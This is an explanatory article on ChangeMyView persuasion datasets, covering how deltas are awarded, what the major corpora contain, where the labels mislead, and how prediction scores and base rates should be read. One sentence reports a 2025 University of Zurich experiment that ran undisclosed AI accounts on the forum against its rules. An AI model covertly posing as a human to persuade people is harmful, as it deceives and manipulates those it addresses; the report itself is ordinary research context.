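# Predicting persuasion from ChangeMyView debates: what the data measure and how context and author history change the results

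## What is ChangeMyView, and what do its datasets contain?

ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit, a social media site made up of topic communities called subreddits. People post an opinion, give their reasons and invite strangers to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, wholly or in part, the poster answers it with a "delta" (Δ), the mathematical symbol for change. Kal Turnbull, then a 17-year-old Scottish musician, started the forum in January 2013 after noticing that his friends all held similar views. It had 211,000 subscribers when Tan, Niculae and colleagues released the dataset from *Winning Arguments* (2016), which much later work builds on. By March 2023 it had over 3 million users, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023).

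Researchers who study persuasion value deltas because each one links a specific piece of text to a person's statement that it changed their mind, and because there are so many of them. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) uses 100,170 posts with 5.8 million replies. Users had tagged roughly 1% of those replies, or about 58,000, as having changed someone's view.

### The rules

*ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) lists the rules then in force, taken from the forum's wiki. A post's title must sum up the view and begin with "CMV:", and the post must explain the reasoning in at least 500 characters. The original poster must personally hold the view, be open to changing it, and be available to start replying within three hours. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) includes the same length, sincerity and three-hour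 requirements. Not every rule existed when the forum opened, as Tan and colleagues point out, so the oldest discussions in the datasets took place under fewer of them.

Other rules apply to challengers, the people who reply to change the original poster's view. In the 2018 wording, a top-level comment (a direct reply to the post) must challenge at least one aspect of the stated view, however minor, or ask a clarifying question. *MoMoE* (2025), a study of AI-assisted moderation, still lists the duty to challenge as the forum's first comment rule. This helps researchers because people who simply agree with the post are not supposed to reply to it directly. But because clarifying questions are allowed, anyone who treats every top-level comment without a delta as a failed argument will include some comments that never argued anything.

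The remaining comment rules forbid rudeness, accusations of bad faith and comments that add nothing. Another rule, as worded in 2018, required users who had acknowledged or hinted at a change of view "in some way" to award a delta, so a delta could be obligatory as well as voluntary. The paraphrase in *MoMoE* mentions only delta abuse or misuse, which is compatible with the 2018 wording.

Volunteer moderators enforce these rules and are strict about tone. *Venire* (2024), which tested a tool for moderators on real comments from the forum, describes the rule against rudeness. Users may insult public figures, since the forum often exists to talk people out of such opinions, but they may not insult each other. One hostile sentence in a three-paragraph comment can break the rule, as can telling someone that they lack "reading comprehension abilities". According to *Content Removal as a Moderation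 Strategy* (2019), moderators replace the offending comment with a notice and usually explain how to appeal, and a third removal within six months brings a temporary ban. Moderators can still read the text of a removed comment but the public cannot, so the forum's public data contain little evidence about whether insults persuade.

The rules also ban undisclosed AI use and automated accounts. University of Zurich researchers broke that ban in an experiment that came to light in 2025, as The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reported.

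### How a delta works

A user awards a delta by replying to a comment with the Δ character or "!delta" and explaining how and why the comment changed their view. DeltaBot, an automated account, finds these replies, confirms the award and updates a public leaderboard. Each challenger's delta total is displayed publicly, so a reader can often see it before weighing the argument. Wiegmann, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Persuasion Strategies of Debaters on Social Media*, found that 80% of 13,254 challengers who had each written at least ten top-level comments had never earned a delta.

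The forum invites "any user" whose view has changed, not only the original poster, to award a delta, according to its own explanation quoted in The Next Web (2019). *Change My Frame* (2024) likewise describes members in general awarding deltas. Tan and colleagues use a narrower definition, counting a delta only when the original poster gives it, and later work on predicting persuasion has generally followed them.

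A discussion can have more than one delta, although Wiegmann and colleagues describe a limit of one. In the 2016 data, original posters who gave any deltas gave 1.5 on average. In an example from *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, a poster who wanted the law to treat massive companies and local businesses differently gave deltas to three replies with different arguments: that "large" is difficult to define, that the law already makes such distinctions, and that the change would hurt the people it was meant to help.

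### One discussion, part by part

*Exploiting Personal Characteristics of Debaters for Predicting Persuasiveness* (Al-Khatib, Völske and colleagues, 2020) includes an excerpt from a discussion about car horns. The original poster argues that cars should have two horns, one angry and one apologetic. Two challengers respond with top-level comments. One points out that drivers already have a standard way to say thanks or sorry, blinking the hazard lights a few times. The other objects that the poster never explained what is wrong with the traditional wave of the hand. The poster replies to the hazard-lights comment that this was news to them and awards a delta.

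Only the hazard-lights comment received a delta. The hand-wave comment, written to the same person about the same proposal, appears in a dataset as a case without a delta. Each comment starts a thread, which is the chain of replies below it. The post and all its threads make up the discussion.

Most discussions are bigger than this. Tan and colleagues give the example of a post about legalizing tontines, in which members pay into a common pool and the survivors share the yearly payout. The post drew 54 replies, which is about average. In one thread, the original poster and a challenger argue politely and at length, but neither changes position. In another thread, which started later, the first comment earned the delta.

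The longer argument was already under way when that winning comment appeared. Conversation context is whatever was said in a discussion before the comment a researcher wants to judge, and original posters sometimes draw on that context. *Venire* reproduces a real exchange in which the original poster believes Taylor Swift is an average musician. A challenger lists her long shows, her output and her support for other artists. In reply, the poster awards the delta but begins by crediting "someone else" with the point that Swift's personality is what makes her stand out.

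User history is what the original poster or the challenger wrote on Reddit, on any subject, before the discussion began. The datasets described below differ mainly in whether they include this history, and for which of the two people.

### The 2016 corpus

Tan and colleagues gathered every discussion from the forum's opening in January 2013 to August 2015 and divided them by date:

| | Training set | Held-out set |
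|---|---|---|
| Discussions begun | January 2013 to 7 May 2015 | 8 May 2015 onward |
| Number of discussions | 18,363 | 2,263 |
| Posts and replies | 1,114,533 | 145,733 |
| Original posters | 12,351 | 1,823 |
| Participants | 69,965 | 16,923 |

Dividing by date means that a model learns from older discussions and faces newer ones in the test, much as it would in use. It does not keep the people apart, since a regular could appear on both sides of the line. (For the same reason, the figure of 86,888 authors that Al-Khatib and colleagues give for this corpus is too high. It is the sum of the two participant counts, so it includes twice anyone active in both periods.)

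The team left out discussions whose original poster had since deleted their account. Reddit shows every deleted account as "[deleted]", so no one can tell whether a delta came from the original poster or from another deleted account. The exclusion is sensible, but it removes whole discussions even if the poster deleted their account long afterwards, and people who leave Reddit may argue differently from people who stay.

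ChangeMyView drew the researchers partly because many people reply to the same post, which states a view and the reasons for it, and try to change the poster's mind. One post in the corpus argues that drivers should choose their own speed as long as they are not reckless. One reply asks who would define "reckless" and how courts would settle fault after a crash. Another describes driving at 65 miles per hour and coming up on a car doing 40. The two replies share many words, but only one changed the poster's opinion. Because the topic and the reader are the same, the difference in outcome must come from the replies or from circumstances such as their timing and authorship.

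The label also comes from the person the argument addressed and belongs to a particular comment, which is uncommon. Musi and colleagues contrast it with a collection of Yahoo News comments in which hired annotators marked whether a comment contained persuasive language or an intent to persuade. These annotators can report what looks persuasive to a bystander, but no participant in the exchange said they had changed their mind.

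Original posters have declared themselves open to other views, which gives researchers enough cases of successful persuasion to study. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the forum therefore shows only whether opinions can shift under favorable conditions.

The corpus is still in use. *I understand your perspective* (2026), which examines persuasion by language models, uses it because everything in it dates from before 2016, so no language model can have written any of the comments. Papers differ in how much of the corpus they use. *I understand your perspective* merges the training and held-out sets and then drops deleted, orphaned and very short entries, which leaves 20,151 posts and 1,193,483 comments. *Change My View?* (2026) uses a subset of 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments.

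### Later collections

Later researchers added user history to their datasets so they could study the people as well as the arguments. The largest of these datasets is Webis-CMV-20, by Al-Khatib and colleagues. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) and *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduce smaller datasets built around original posters with a substantial history.

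| Collection | Period | Size | User history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | January 2013 to August 2015 | 20,626 discussions; 1.26 million posts and replies | No separate history |
| Al-Khatib and colleagues | January 2013 to September 2017 | 65,169 discussions; 3.45 million posts and replies | Original posters and challengers, from all of Reddit |
| Zhang and colleagues | Test posts 2023–2024; history 2013–2022 | 133 test posts by 41 original posters | Original posters only: 7,514 earlier ChangeMyView conversations |
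| Park and colleagues | (published 2026) | 1,676 posts by 1,326 original posters | Original posters only, from ChangeMyView and other subreddits |

No ChangeMyView discussion can predate January 2013, though a participant's history elsewhere on Reddit can. Al-Khatib and colleagues mistakenly date the forum's founding to 2005, perhaps because Reddit itself opened that year, and papers that reuse their corpus repeat the date.

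The dataset in *PRIME* is much smaller than the others and strictly selected. *PRIME* includes only original posters who awarded at least ten deltas between 2013 and 2022 and at least one more in 2023 or 2024. That left 56 people and 327 test cases, which a further filter for difficulty cut to 41 people and 133 cases. It counts each pairing of a post with one top-level comment as a "conversation", so a single old discussion can supply dozens. The history gives unusually direct evidence of what persuades each person. For each original poster, it contains an average of 28 earlier replies that won a delta from that person and 155 that did not. But these people have publicly changed their minds many times, so a method that works on them may not work equally well on someone posting for the first time.

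Park and colleagues set a lower minimum of 15 earlier posts or comments anywhere on Reddit. The median history in their data has between 57 and 71 items, depending on the subset, and the longest has 19,583. They report that no original poster appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. However, the three sets have 1,257, 69 and 69 original posters, which add up to 1,395 rather than the reported total of 1,326. The total would match if the same 69 people supplied both the validation and the test posts, and the longest history is identical in those two sets. In that case, the training set would still contain no test users, but any choices the team made using the validation posts would have been tuned to the people in the test set.

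They also kept only discussions with at least one comment that earned a delta and at least one that didn't. This selection changes how common success appears to be. In their training set, the average post has 1.77 comments with a delta and 33.06 without, so about 5% of comments have one, compared with roughly 1% of all replies in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) filters Webis-CMV-20 more strictly and counts whole threads instead of single comments. From about 602,706 threads, it keeps the 1,822 that have at least five comments and 30 sentences and meet its other criteria. Of these, 327 (18%) contain a delta. The experiments then use 250 threads with a delta and 250 without.

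## What does a delta show about persuasion, and what does it miss?

Studies that use these datasets treat a delta as a sign that a comment persuaded the original poster, and most treat the lack of one as a sign that it did not. But a change of mind becomes a correct label only if five things happen in order:

1. The original poster reads the comment.
2. The comment shifts the poster's view, wholly or in part.
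3. The poster notices the shift.
4. The poster chooses to acknowledge it in public.
5. The poster credits the comment that caused it.

If a comment changes the poster's view but the process then breaks down at step 3, 4 or 5, the result is a false negative, a persuasive comment with no delta. The label on an unread comment is literally correct because the comment persuaded nobody, but the missing delta is no evidence that the argument was weak. Posters can also award a delta when their view has hardly moved, which produces a false positive. Researchers cannot count either error directly because the public data don't show what posters privately thought. They have indirect evidence about some of these failures and only arguments about the rest.

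### Persuasive comments without a delta

Original posters often receive more comments than they are likely to read. In the 3,051 discussions covered by *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions*, the average post drew 93 comments from 38 challengers. When someone won a delta, about 58 replies came before the award on average, and 34 came after it. A poster who has already conceded has less reason to read the later replies, so a good argument that arrives late may earn no delta because the poster never read it.

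Reddit's public data do not record which comments a poster opened, so researchers rely on the poster's visible activity. For their comparison of winning and losing arguments, Tan and colleagues required at least ten challengers in the discussion and at least three unsuccessful lines of argument before the poster's last reply. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, kept a thread only if it ended before the poster's final comment anywhere in the discussion. Both filters show that the poster was still active, but not that they read a particular comment. *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018) is stricter and includes only comments that the poster answered. The poster almost certainly read those comments, but this filter also discards arguments that the poster read and did not answer, which are real failures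 to persuade.

Posters who leave early cause a similar problem. The three-hour rule, which *ARGUS* (2026) still mentions, covers when posters start replying, not how long they stay. To deal with absent posters, *In Opinion Holders' Shoes* (Guo, Zhang and Singh, 2020) dropped every discussion in which the poster never replied or never awarded a delta, but this also removed posters who listened to everyone and remained unconvinced.

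Deltas miss posters who change their minds and say nothing. Dutta, Das and Chakraborty (2019) point out in *Changing Views* that a person may stop commenting after an argument has convinced them. The forum requires users to award a delta if they hint at a change of view, but this rule doesn't apply to people who give no hint. Priniski and Horne (2018), in *Attitude Change on Reddit's Change My View*, also acknowledge that some users may be unwilling to award a delta after changing their minds. They suggest that future researchers survey these users, which none of the studies in this group did.

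Small and slow shifts are even harder to detect. Someone who thinks about an argument for a week and then drops the opinion without saying so does not show up in the data, although a survey before and after the conversation might catch part of the change. *Change My View?* argues that deltas probably understate partial, private and delayed shifts, and treats its findings as conservative about how often persuasion happens. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure how many such shifts occur.

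Guo and colleagues checked deltas against outside judgments by asking 29 US military reservists to rate the persuasiveness of comments from 72 discussions on a scale from 1 to 5. The 102 comments with a delta averaged 3.42 and the 2,844 without one averaged 3.18. The reservists rated far more comments as persuasive than had won deltas, and the correlation between their average ratings and the deltas was only 0.16.

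That correlation understates the agreement because only about 3% of the comments had a delta, and a correlation with such a rare label stays low even when the ratings rank comments fairly well. The same paper includes a calculation that is less sensitive to rarity. If one picks a random comment with a delta and a random comment without one, the reservists' average rating is higher for the delta comment about 77% of the time. Bystanders and original posters therefore seem to respond to some of the same things. One may be length, since the reservists tended to rate long comments highly and Tan and colleagues found that winning arguments are longer. But the ratings cannot distinguish comments that changed the poster's mind without earning a delta from comments that impressed only the reservists.

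### Deltas without much change of mind

A poster who has answered many commenters without conceding anything may award a delta for a minor point to avoid looking stubborn or breaking the rule on openness. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

There is some evidence that the pressure to give deltas is limited. Tan and colleagues found that about 70% of discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster ended without a delta. No challenger won a delta in the 129 exchanges where the challenger wrote six or more replies in a back-and-forth with the poster, and with five replies the success rate was about one in 3,000. If posters often gave deltas to be polite or to end an argument, some should appear in these long exchanges.

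Dutta and colleagues trained a neural network to tell which chains of comments had earned a delta. The chains could include the poster's own replies, and in the example they analyze, the network gave the most weight to a sentence containing "changed my view". In such cases it was detecting a statement that persuasion had already happened, which is easier than judging whether an argument will persuade. It also wrongly classified chains as successful when the poster had written something like "you may be correct, but". These errors show that some posters agree politely and still withhold the delta, but not how many others write the same kind of sentence and award one.

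The more common difficulty may be that a sincere delta can reflect only a small change of view. *Change My View?* distinguishes full reversals, in which posters abandon their view, from modifications, in which they qualify it, and concessions, in which they grant a good point without fully changing their mind. All three can earn a delta, and Guo and colleagues note that how far a view moved cannot be measured from the data.

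In one example, a poster argues that random encounters, the unannounced battles in games like the *Final Fantasy* series, are a bad game mechanic. A challenger replies that people who like gambling enjoy such mechanics. The poster answers that they "suddenly got sentimental" about random encounters and don't quite want them to go away. Someone could feel this way and still think the mechanic is bad, yet the dataset counts the comment as a success, just as it would if the poster had completely reversed their view.

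*ARGUS* notes that posters usually explain their deltas, so researchers could sort many awards by how much the poster's view changed. *Change My View?* sets out the categories but analyzes only whether a delta was awarded, so it doesn't count the deltas in each one. Without that count, researchers can't rule out that a model trained on deltas is learning partly to find details that posters will readily give up.

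### Which comment gets the credit?

The random-encounters discussion also shows how several comments can contribute to one award. Guo and colleagues call the poster Alice. An early challenger, Bob, argued that old gaming systems could not handle anything else and that the mechanic survived for generations because people liked it. Alice disputed the point about old systems and ignored the one about popularity. Two more challengers, Chris and Dave, then argued with her about whether random encounters are addictive and whether fun is subjective. Alice changed her view after Ella, the fourth challenger, observed that many people enjoy this kind of mechanic.

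Ella's point was close to the one Alice had ignored when Bob made it, but in the data Bob's comment is a failure and Ella's is a success. Guo and colleagues believe that the comments in between had a cumulative influence that Alice wasn't aware of. Ella may also have put the point better, or Alice may have overlooked it the first time because Bob opened with a claim she thought was false. The text of the discussion fits all three explanations.

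Dutta and colleagues argue that when several people try to persuade someone, only that person can say which chain of arguments succeeded. But even that person may not know, if Guo and colleagues are right that people can be influenced unconsciously.

Researchers have tried to reduce the problem by changing the unit they study. Dutta and colleagues classify whole chains of three to eleven comments, so earlier comments in a successful chain also get credit. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh keep only exchanges between the poster and a single challenger. Both methods help within a thread, but neither accounts for influence from other threads, which the poster can read at the same time. That influence may be the larger problem, because when Priniski and Horne traced each delta back to the start of its thread, they usually found only one reply to credit.

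Posters can share credit by awarding several deltas or by naming someone else in their explanation, as the poster in the Taylor Swift discussion did. But being named does not give that person's comment a delta.

Shared credit matters most when researchers compare similar arguments. For every winning line of argument, Tan and colleagues looked for the losing one in the same discussion whose opening comment shared the most vocabulary with it. This is a sensible way to hold the subject constant, but it also makes it more likely that the "losing" argument made the same point earlier and did some of the persuading.

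### Who posts, and on which topics?

Original posters are volunteers, and the forum's users are unusually active on Reddit. *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues, 2022) compared ChangeMyView users with users of AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum. ChangeMyView users had taken part in 107 subreddits on average, against 46 for the AskReddit group, and had written more than four times as many comments in subreddits about politics and society. Posters who had awarded a delta were similar to those who had not, averaging 110 and 104 subreddits. On these measures, ChangeMyView users differ from AskReddit users much more than posters who awarded a delta differ from those who did not.

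*Change My View?* adds that users select themselves for good-faith debate and fluency in English. It also says that polarizing political topics are under-represented, but gives no figure. Petruzzellis and colleagues used an automatic classifier that labeled about 46,000 of 65,000 posts as sociopolitical. Politics in general is therefore not scarce, but the most divisive issues could still be, because the category is broad and includes cultural and social questions.

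Some topics seem to yield deltas more often than others. Tan and colleagues found that views on food and on books were among the most open to change, while views on government and on sex and body weight were among the most resistant. However, information about topics did not improve their predictions, which suggests that the differences are modest.

Priniski and Horne tested whether people change their minds less often about moral and social questions. They registered their hypothesis in advance and collected 500 of the forum's top posts, with more than 100,000 comments. Priniski sorted the posts into "sociomoral" ones, such as a complaint about US military spending, and all others, such as the claim that Luigi is the superior Mario brother. A second coder who did not know the hypothesis sorted 125 of the posts again and agreed in 88.8% of cases. The researchers counted deltas awarded by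 anyone in the discussion, not only the original poster.

Sociomoral posts drew about 30% more comments, and challengers and others in those discussions cited more evidence. These discussions produced an estimated 12% fewer deltas, but the 95% interval ran from about 31% fewer to 12% more, so the data do not establish a difference. The paper's results section reports similar rates of attitude change, but its discussion of limitations describes sociomoral views as harder to change.

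Part of the disagreement comes from whether one counts deltas per discussion or per comment. If two discussions produce the same number of deltas but one has 30% more comments, the average comment in the longer discussion is less likely to earn a delta. When Priniski and Horne adjusted for the number of comments and the amount of evidence, their estimates leaned towards fewer deltas on sociomoral topics, though most of the intervals still included zero. Any resistance to changing moral views on the forum therefore looks slight.

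Priniski and Horne also found about two deltas per 400 comments, and argue from this low rate that the forum's users may be no easier to persuade than anyone else. The argument is weak because it uses a rate per comment to draw a conclusion about people. In a discussion with 400 comments and two deltas, the original poster may have changed their mind. In the data of Tan and colleagues, about 30% of posters in active discussions awarded a delta, although only a small share of comments earned one. Priniski and Horne also compared the forum with everyday experience, in which people rarely seem to change their minds, and did not measure the general population.

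The people who reply are not a random selection either. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as achievement, people expressed in their writing. They then compared the values in each post with those its challengers usually expressed in other discussions. Challengers were slightly more likely to win a delta when their usual values were closer to the poster's. Each standard deviation of added distance went with about 8% lower odds of a delta. Deltas therefore come slightly more often from pairs of people who had less to disagree about.

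### Does the change last?

Tan and colleagues left open whether changes of view on the forum affect what people do. Petruzzellis and colleagues looked for such effects in 51 subreddits about politics and society. They compared about 14,000 users who awarded a delta with about 15,000 who posted without awarding one. They counted a user as leaving a subreddit if the user commented there in the year before their post but not in the year after, and as joining it if the reverse was true.

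Overall, users who awarded a delta were no more likely than others to join or leave subreddits. The researchers did find that they were more likely to join or leave seven subreddits, most of them devoted to satire and memes, such as PoliticalHumor and LateStageCapitalism. The clearest case was The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, which users were roughly 20% more likely to leave after awarding a delta. But these departures are hard to interpret because they seem to coincide with Reddit's decision to quarantine and eventually ban the forum.

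In the other six subreddits, users who awarded a delta were more likely to join and also more likely to leave. Petruzzellis and colleagues suggest that satire attracts some people and repels others. Alternatively, people may comment there only occasionally, and so appear to join and leave whatever their opinions. Posting on ChangeMyView at all was more strongly associated with later behavior than awarding a delta was. The forum's posters had about 1.5 times the odds of changing their participation compared with similar AskReddit users.

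The text of a user's ChangeMyView post alone also predicted which subreddits they would join or leave, almost as well as their whole record of participation did. The researchers ran this test only on people who had awarded a delta, so it links later behavior to the subject of the post, not to the change of mind. They present the study as observational and do not claim that changing one's view caused users to join or leave subreddits.

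Participation is an indirect measure, because a person can change their mind about a topic and keep reading the same forums. None of these studies asked original posters weeks or months later whether they still held the new view, so a delta is only a report of what the poster thought that day.

### Deltas compared with votes

Reddit users can vote comments up or down, and a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Wiegmann and colleagues treat the score as the community's view of how persuasive a comment is. Scores have the practical advantages of reflecting many people's reactions and forming a scale, whereas a delta is either awarded or not.

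But an upvote doesn't always mean that a comment persuaded someone. People also upvote to show approval, appreciation or agreement, and a reader who disagreed with the post from the start can upvote a counterargument without changing their mind. Wiegmann and colleagues also cite earlier research that found a comment's score depends on how early it is posted and how many deltas its author has already received.

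Votes are not an independent check on deltas either. Reddit displays the highest-scoring comments first, so the original poster is more likely to see popular comments. A delta can also influence later votes, since voters can see that the comment has already earned one.

Even so, deltas and votes partly agree. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* compares six patterns of argument and finds that comments built on causes and examples win the most deltas. Comments that question the relevance or assumptions of what someone said are 42% less likely to win one. These differences mostly hold across subjects, including gun control, religion and duties to animals. An exception is reasoning from probability, which usually helps but loses its advantage in discussions of race and morality, perhaps because readers dislike generalizations about groups. The patterns rank in the same order by votes,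 but with smaller differences, so voters and original posters seem to favor similar arguments.

Unlike votes and bystanders' ratings, deltas come from the person the argument was meant to persuade. Dutta and colleagues note that an outsider can judge the quality of an argument, but people sometimes run out of replies and still keep their view. To award a delta, the poster has to tell a stranger in public that an opinion they recently defended at length was at least partly wrong, and is expected to explain why. The poster gains little from doing so, because the leaderboard credits the challenger. Observational data rarely include this kind of voluntary admission.

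This defense applies much more to the award of a delta than to its absence. A delta is the poster's own statement that a comment changed their view, even if the change was small or other comments helped. When a comment has no delta, it may have been weak, or the poster may have missed it, changed their mind silently or credited someone else. If a model gives such a comment a high score, the model may be wrong, or the comment may have persuaded the poster without getting a delta. Guo and colleagues allowed for this by checking whether the comments that won deltas ranked near the top, instead of counting every highly ranked comment without a delta as a mistake.

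## How is persuasion turned into a prediction task, and how should the scores be read?

Researchers turn deltas into a prediction task by choosing what text a model receives, what it must predict and which comments count as failures. Four designs are common, and their scores can't be compared directly because a model that always gives the same answer or relies on a simple shortcut does much better in some designs than in others.

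### Four tasks

In the paired task, a model receives two arguments against the same post and picks the one that won the delta. Tan and colleagues built 3,456 such pairs for training and 807 for testing. They used Jaccard similarity to match each winner with a similar losing argument. After removing very common words such as "the", they divided the number of distinct words that two opening comments share by the number that appear in either. If each comment has 40 distinct words remaining and they share 10, the similarity is 10/70, or about 0.14. The team also dropped opening comments of fewer than 50 words, to avoid clarifying questions.

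Both replies in a pair answer the same post by the same original poster, on roughly the same subject, but they can differ in length, timing and challenger. In the speed-limit pair described earlier, the longer reply won. A model that only counts words picks the winner in about 60% of test pairs, so a model of wording has to beat 60% rather than the 50% expected by chance. Tan and colleagues therefore added a version of the task that cuts the longer opening comment to the length of the shorter one, which reduces the word-count model to chance. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses a looser control on length, keeping only pairs in which both opening comments have between 20 and 1,200 words. That removes just 45 of the training pairs, and a 60-word comment can still be paired with one of 1,000 words.

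Tan and colleagues ran the task both on the challenger's opening comment alone and on everything the challenger wrote in that line of argument. When the model receives only the opening comment, the label may reflect something the challenger wrote later.

The paired task also reveals that exactly one of the two arguments succeeded, which nobody would know in practice. In the single-comment task, a model receives the post and one comment and predicts whether that comment earns a delta. Park and colleagues use this design, instructing a language model to take on the poster's identity and answer "yes" or "no", with or without a user profile. Comments on the same post share a poster and a subject, but successful comments are not matched to similar unsuccessful ones. The model therefore has to judge how likely success is, as well as which arguments are better. The selection of posts still reveals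 some information about the outcome, because every post in their data has at least one comment with a delta.

In the post-only task, Tan and colleagues tested whether the wording of a post, without the arguments made against it, predicts whether its author will award a delta to anyone. They used 10,743 posts for training and 1,529 for testing, all with at least ten challengers and at least one reply from the poster. These minimums make it less likely that a view looks resistant only because few people argued against it. The quality of the arguments still varies, and the model cannot account for this because its only input is the post. The task is hard. People did no better than chance on a paired version, and the best model's AUC was 0.54.

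In the forecasting task, a model receives a discussion up to some point and estimates whether a delta will follow. *Change My View?* cuts each thread at a random turn and asks a language model to rate the chance of a change of view from 1 to 10. Ratings of 1 and 10 become probabilities of 0 and 1. Because the cut is random, the amount of discussion the model sees varies. One forecast may rest on a single reply and another on a long exchange in which the poster has already begun to concede.

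### What the scores measure

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picks the winner. Every pair has exactly one winner, so random guessing is right about 50% of the time, no matter how rare deltas are on the forum.

As an example for the other tasks, suppose a post has ten comments, two of which earned a delta. A model ranks all ten by how likely each is to earn a delta, and the two that did are ranked first and fourth. The model predicts a delta for its top three.

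- Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right. One of the three is right, so precision is 0.33.
- Recall is the share of delta comments that get a "yes". The model finds one of the two, so recall is 0.50.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 0.40.
- AUC is the probability that a random delta comment ranks above a random comment without one. There are 2 × 8 = 16 such combinations, and the delta comment ranks higher in 14 of them, so AUC is 0.875.

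Ordinary accuracy is misleading here because the model gets seven of the ten comments right, while answering "no" every time would get eight right without finding any deltas.

F1 depends on the cutoff between "yes" and "no" predictions, but AUC does not. If the same model predicted "yes" for its top four comments, F1 would rise to 0.67 while AUC stayed at 0.875. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. In Park and colleagues' experiments without user history, Llama-3.1-8B has a higher F1 than GPT-4o mini (0.35 against 0.25) but a lower AUC (0.57 against 0.64).

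AUC and pairwise accuracy both compare successes with failures, but when researchers pool comments from many posts, most of the comparisons behind an AUC involve two different posts. A model can then score higher by identifying posters who award deltas easily, even if it cannot distinguish good arguments from bad ones. The paired task prevents this because both comments in a pair reply to the same post.

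### Base rates depend on the unit and the filter

A reader needs the base rate (the share of cases with a delta) to judge a precision or F1 score. Published base rates for ChangeMyView range from about 1% to 30%.

Part of that range comes from *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of language-model agents that propose and test hypotheses, including some about what makes a counterargument persuasive. The researchers told the professors who reviewed the system's work that 10–15% of counterarguments typically earn a delta. In the full corpus of *ARGUS*, which studies storytelling in arguments, the rate is about a tenth as high.

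| Data | Unit | Main filter | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Discussion | At least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster | About 30% |
| Sengupta and colleagues | Counterargument | About seven comments per post | 10–15% |
| Park and colleagues, test set | Comment | Posts with at least one delta comment and one without | 6.7% |
| *ARGUS*, annotated texts | Post or comment | The 100 discussions richest in stories | 2.3% |
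| *ARGUS*, full corpus | Comment | No discussions started by moderators or automated accounts | 1.1% |

Most of the gap between Sengupta and colleagues' dataset and the full *ARGUS* corpus in the share of comments that earned a delta comes from how many comments each includes per post. Sengupta and colleagues' dataset has about 700,000 comments on 100,000 posts, or seven per post. In it, 19.9% of first comments and 9.5% of later ones earned a delta, or about 0.77 deltas per post. The *ARGUS* corpus has a fairly similar 0.57 deltas per post, but 50 comments per post. The smaller dataset probably leaves out most of the replies deeper in the threads, which seldom earn deltas.

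The 2.3% figure means that only about 14 of the 620 annotated texts in *ARGUS* earned a delta. Some of the 620 are original posts, which cannot earn one. The study considers this sample too small for analyzing persuasion and uses the full corpus instead.

The same model can look good or useless depending on the base rate. For example, a classifier might predict a delta for 65% of comments that have one and 35% of comments that don't. If half of the test comments have a delta, 65% of its positive predictions are correct. At the 1.1% base rate of the full *ARGUS* corpus, only about 2% are correct, although the classifier separates the two kinds of comment equally well in both cases.

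Base rates also help interpret accuracy figures. Sengupta and colleagues report accuracies between 59% and 78% for several methods on 500 ChangeMyView test cases. If only 10–15% of those cases had a delta, always answering "no" would score 85–90%, higher than any of the methods. The test set was therefore probably much closer to an even split, in which case guessing would score near 50%.

### What does answering "yes" every time score?

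The test set of Park and colleagues has 168 posts. On average, a post has 2.54 comments with a delta and 35.30 without, so the base rate is

p = 2.54 / (2.54 + 35.30) ≈ 0.067.

A model that answers "yes" to everything finds every delta, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the base rate, because that is the share of all comments that carry a delta. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p) ≈ 0.13.

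An F1 of 0.30 on this set would be more than twice the score from giving the same answer every time, though it would look poor to someone used to scores near 1.

The two per-post averages in this calculation cover the same 168 posts, so their ratio gives the correct share for all the comments pooled, about 427 out of 6,357. That share does not describe a typical post, because a few very long discussions supply many of the comments without a delta. The median post has 1.5 comments with a delta and 19 without. If researchers average F1 scores computed for each post, they have to compute the "yes" baseline the same way.

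A more serious problem is that the experiment leaves out some comments that could be in those counts. Park and colleagues restrict their main task to top-level comments. A successful case is a top-level comment that received a delta directly, and a failed case is one from a thread in which the poster never awarded a delta. (Their wording could also mean that the poster awarded no delta anywhere in the discussion, but then there would be no failed cases, since every post in the data has a delta.) If a later reply in the thread won the delta, the opening comment counts as neither. This sensibly avoids counting an argument as a failure when it led to a success, but it changes both numbers in the ratio.

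The published scores suggest that the base rate in the scored task is well above 6.7%. Without user history, Llama-3.1-8B has an F1 of 0.35 but an AUC of only 0.57, so it ranks comments barely better than chance. At a base rate of 6.7%, an F1 of 0.35 would require something like a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.40. The model's "yes" answers would then be right more than four times as often as random picks, which is unlikely with such a low AUC. Answering "yes" every time would reach an F1 of 0.35 if about 21% of the scored comments had a delta (p = F1 / (2 − F1)). Averaging F1 by post could also explain part of the mismatch. The always-"yes" baseline of 0.13 is right for all the comments in the test set but may be much too low for the experiment.

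*Change My View?* shows how forecasts can have a high F1 but little skill. The study scores probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The outcome is 1 if a delta follows and 0 if not, so a forecast of 0.7 before a delta contributes (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The Brier skill score compares the model's Brier score with that of a forecaster who gives the base rate every time. It is positive if the model does better than this baseline and negative if it does worse.

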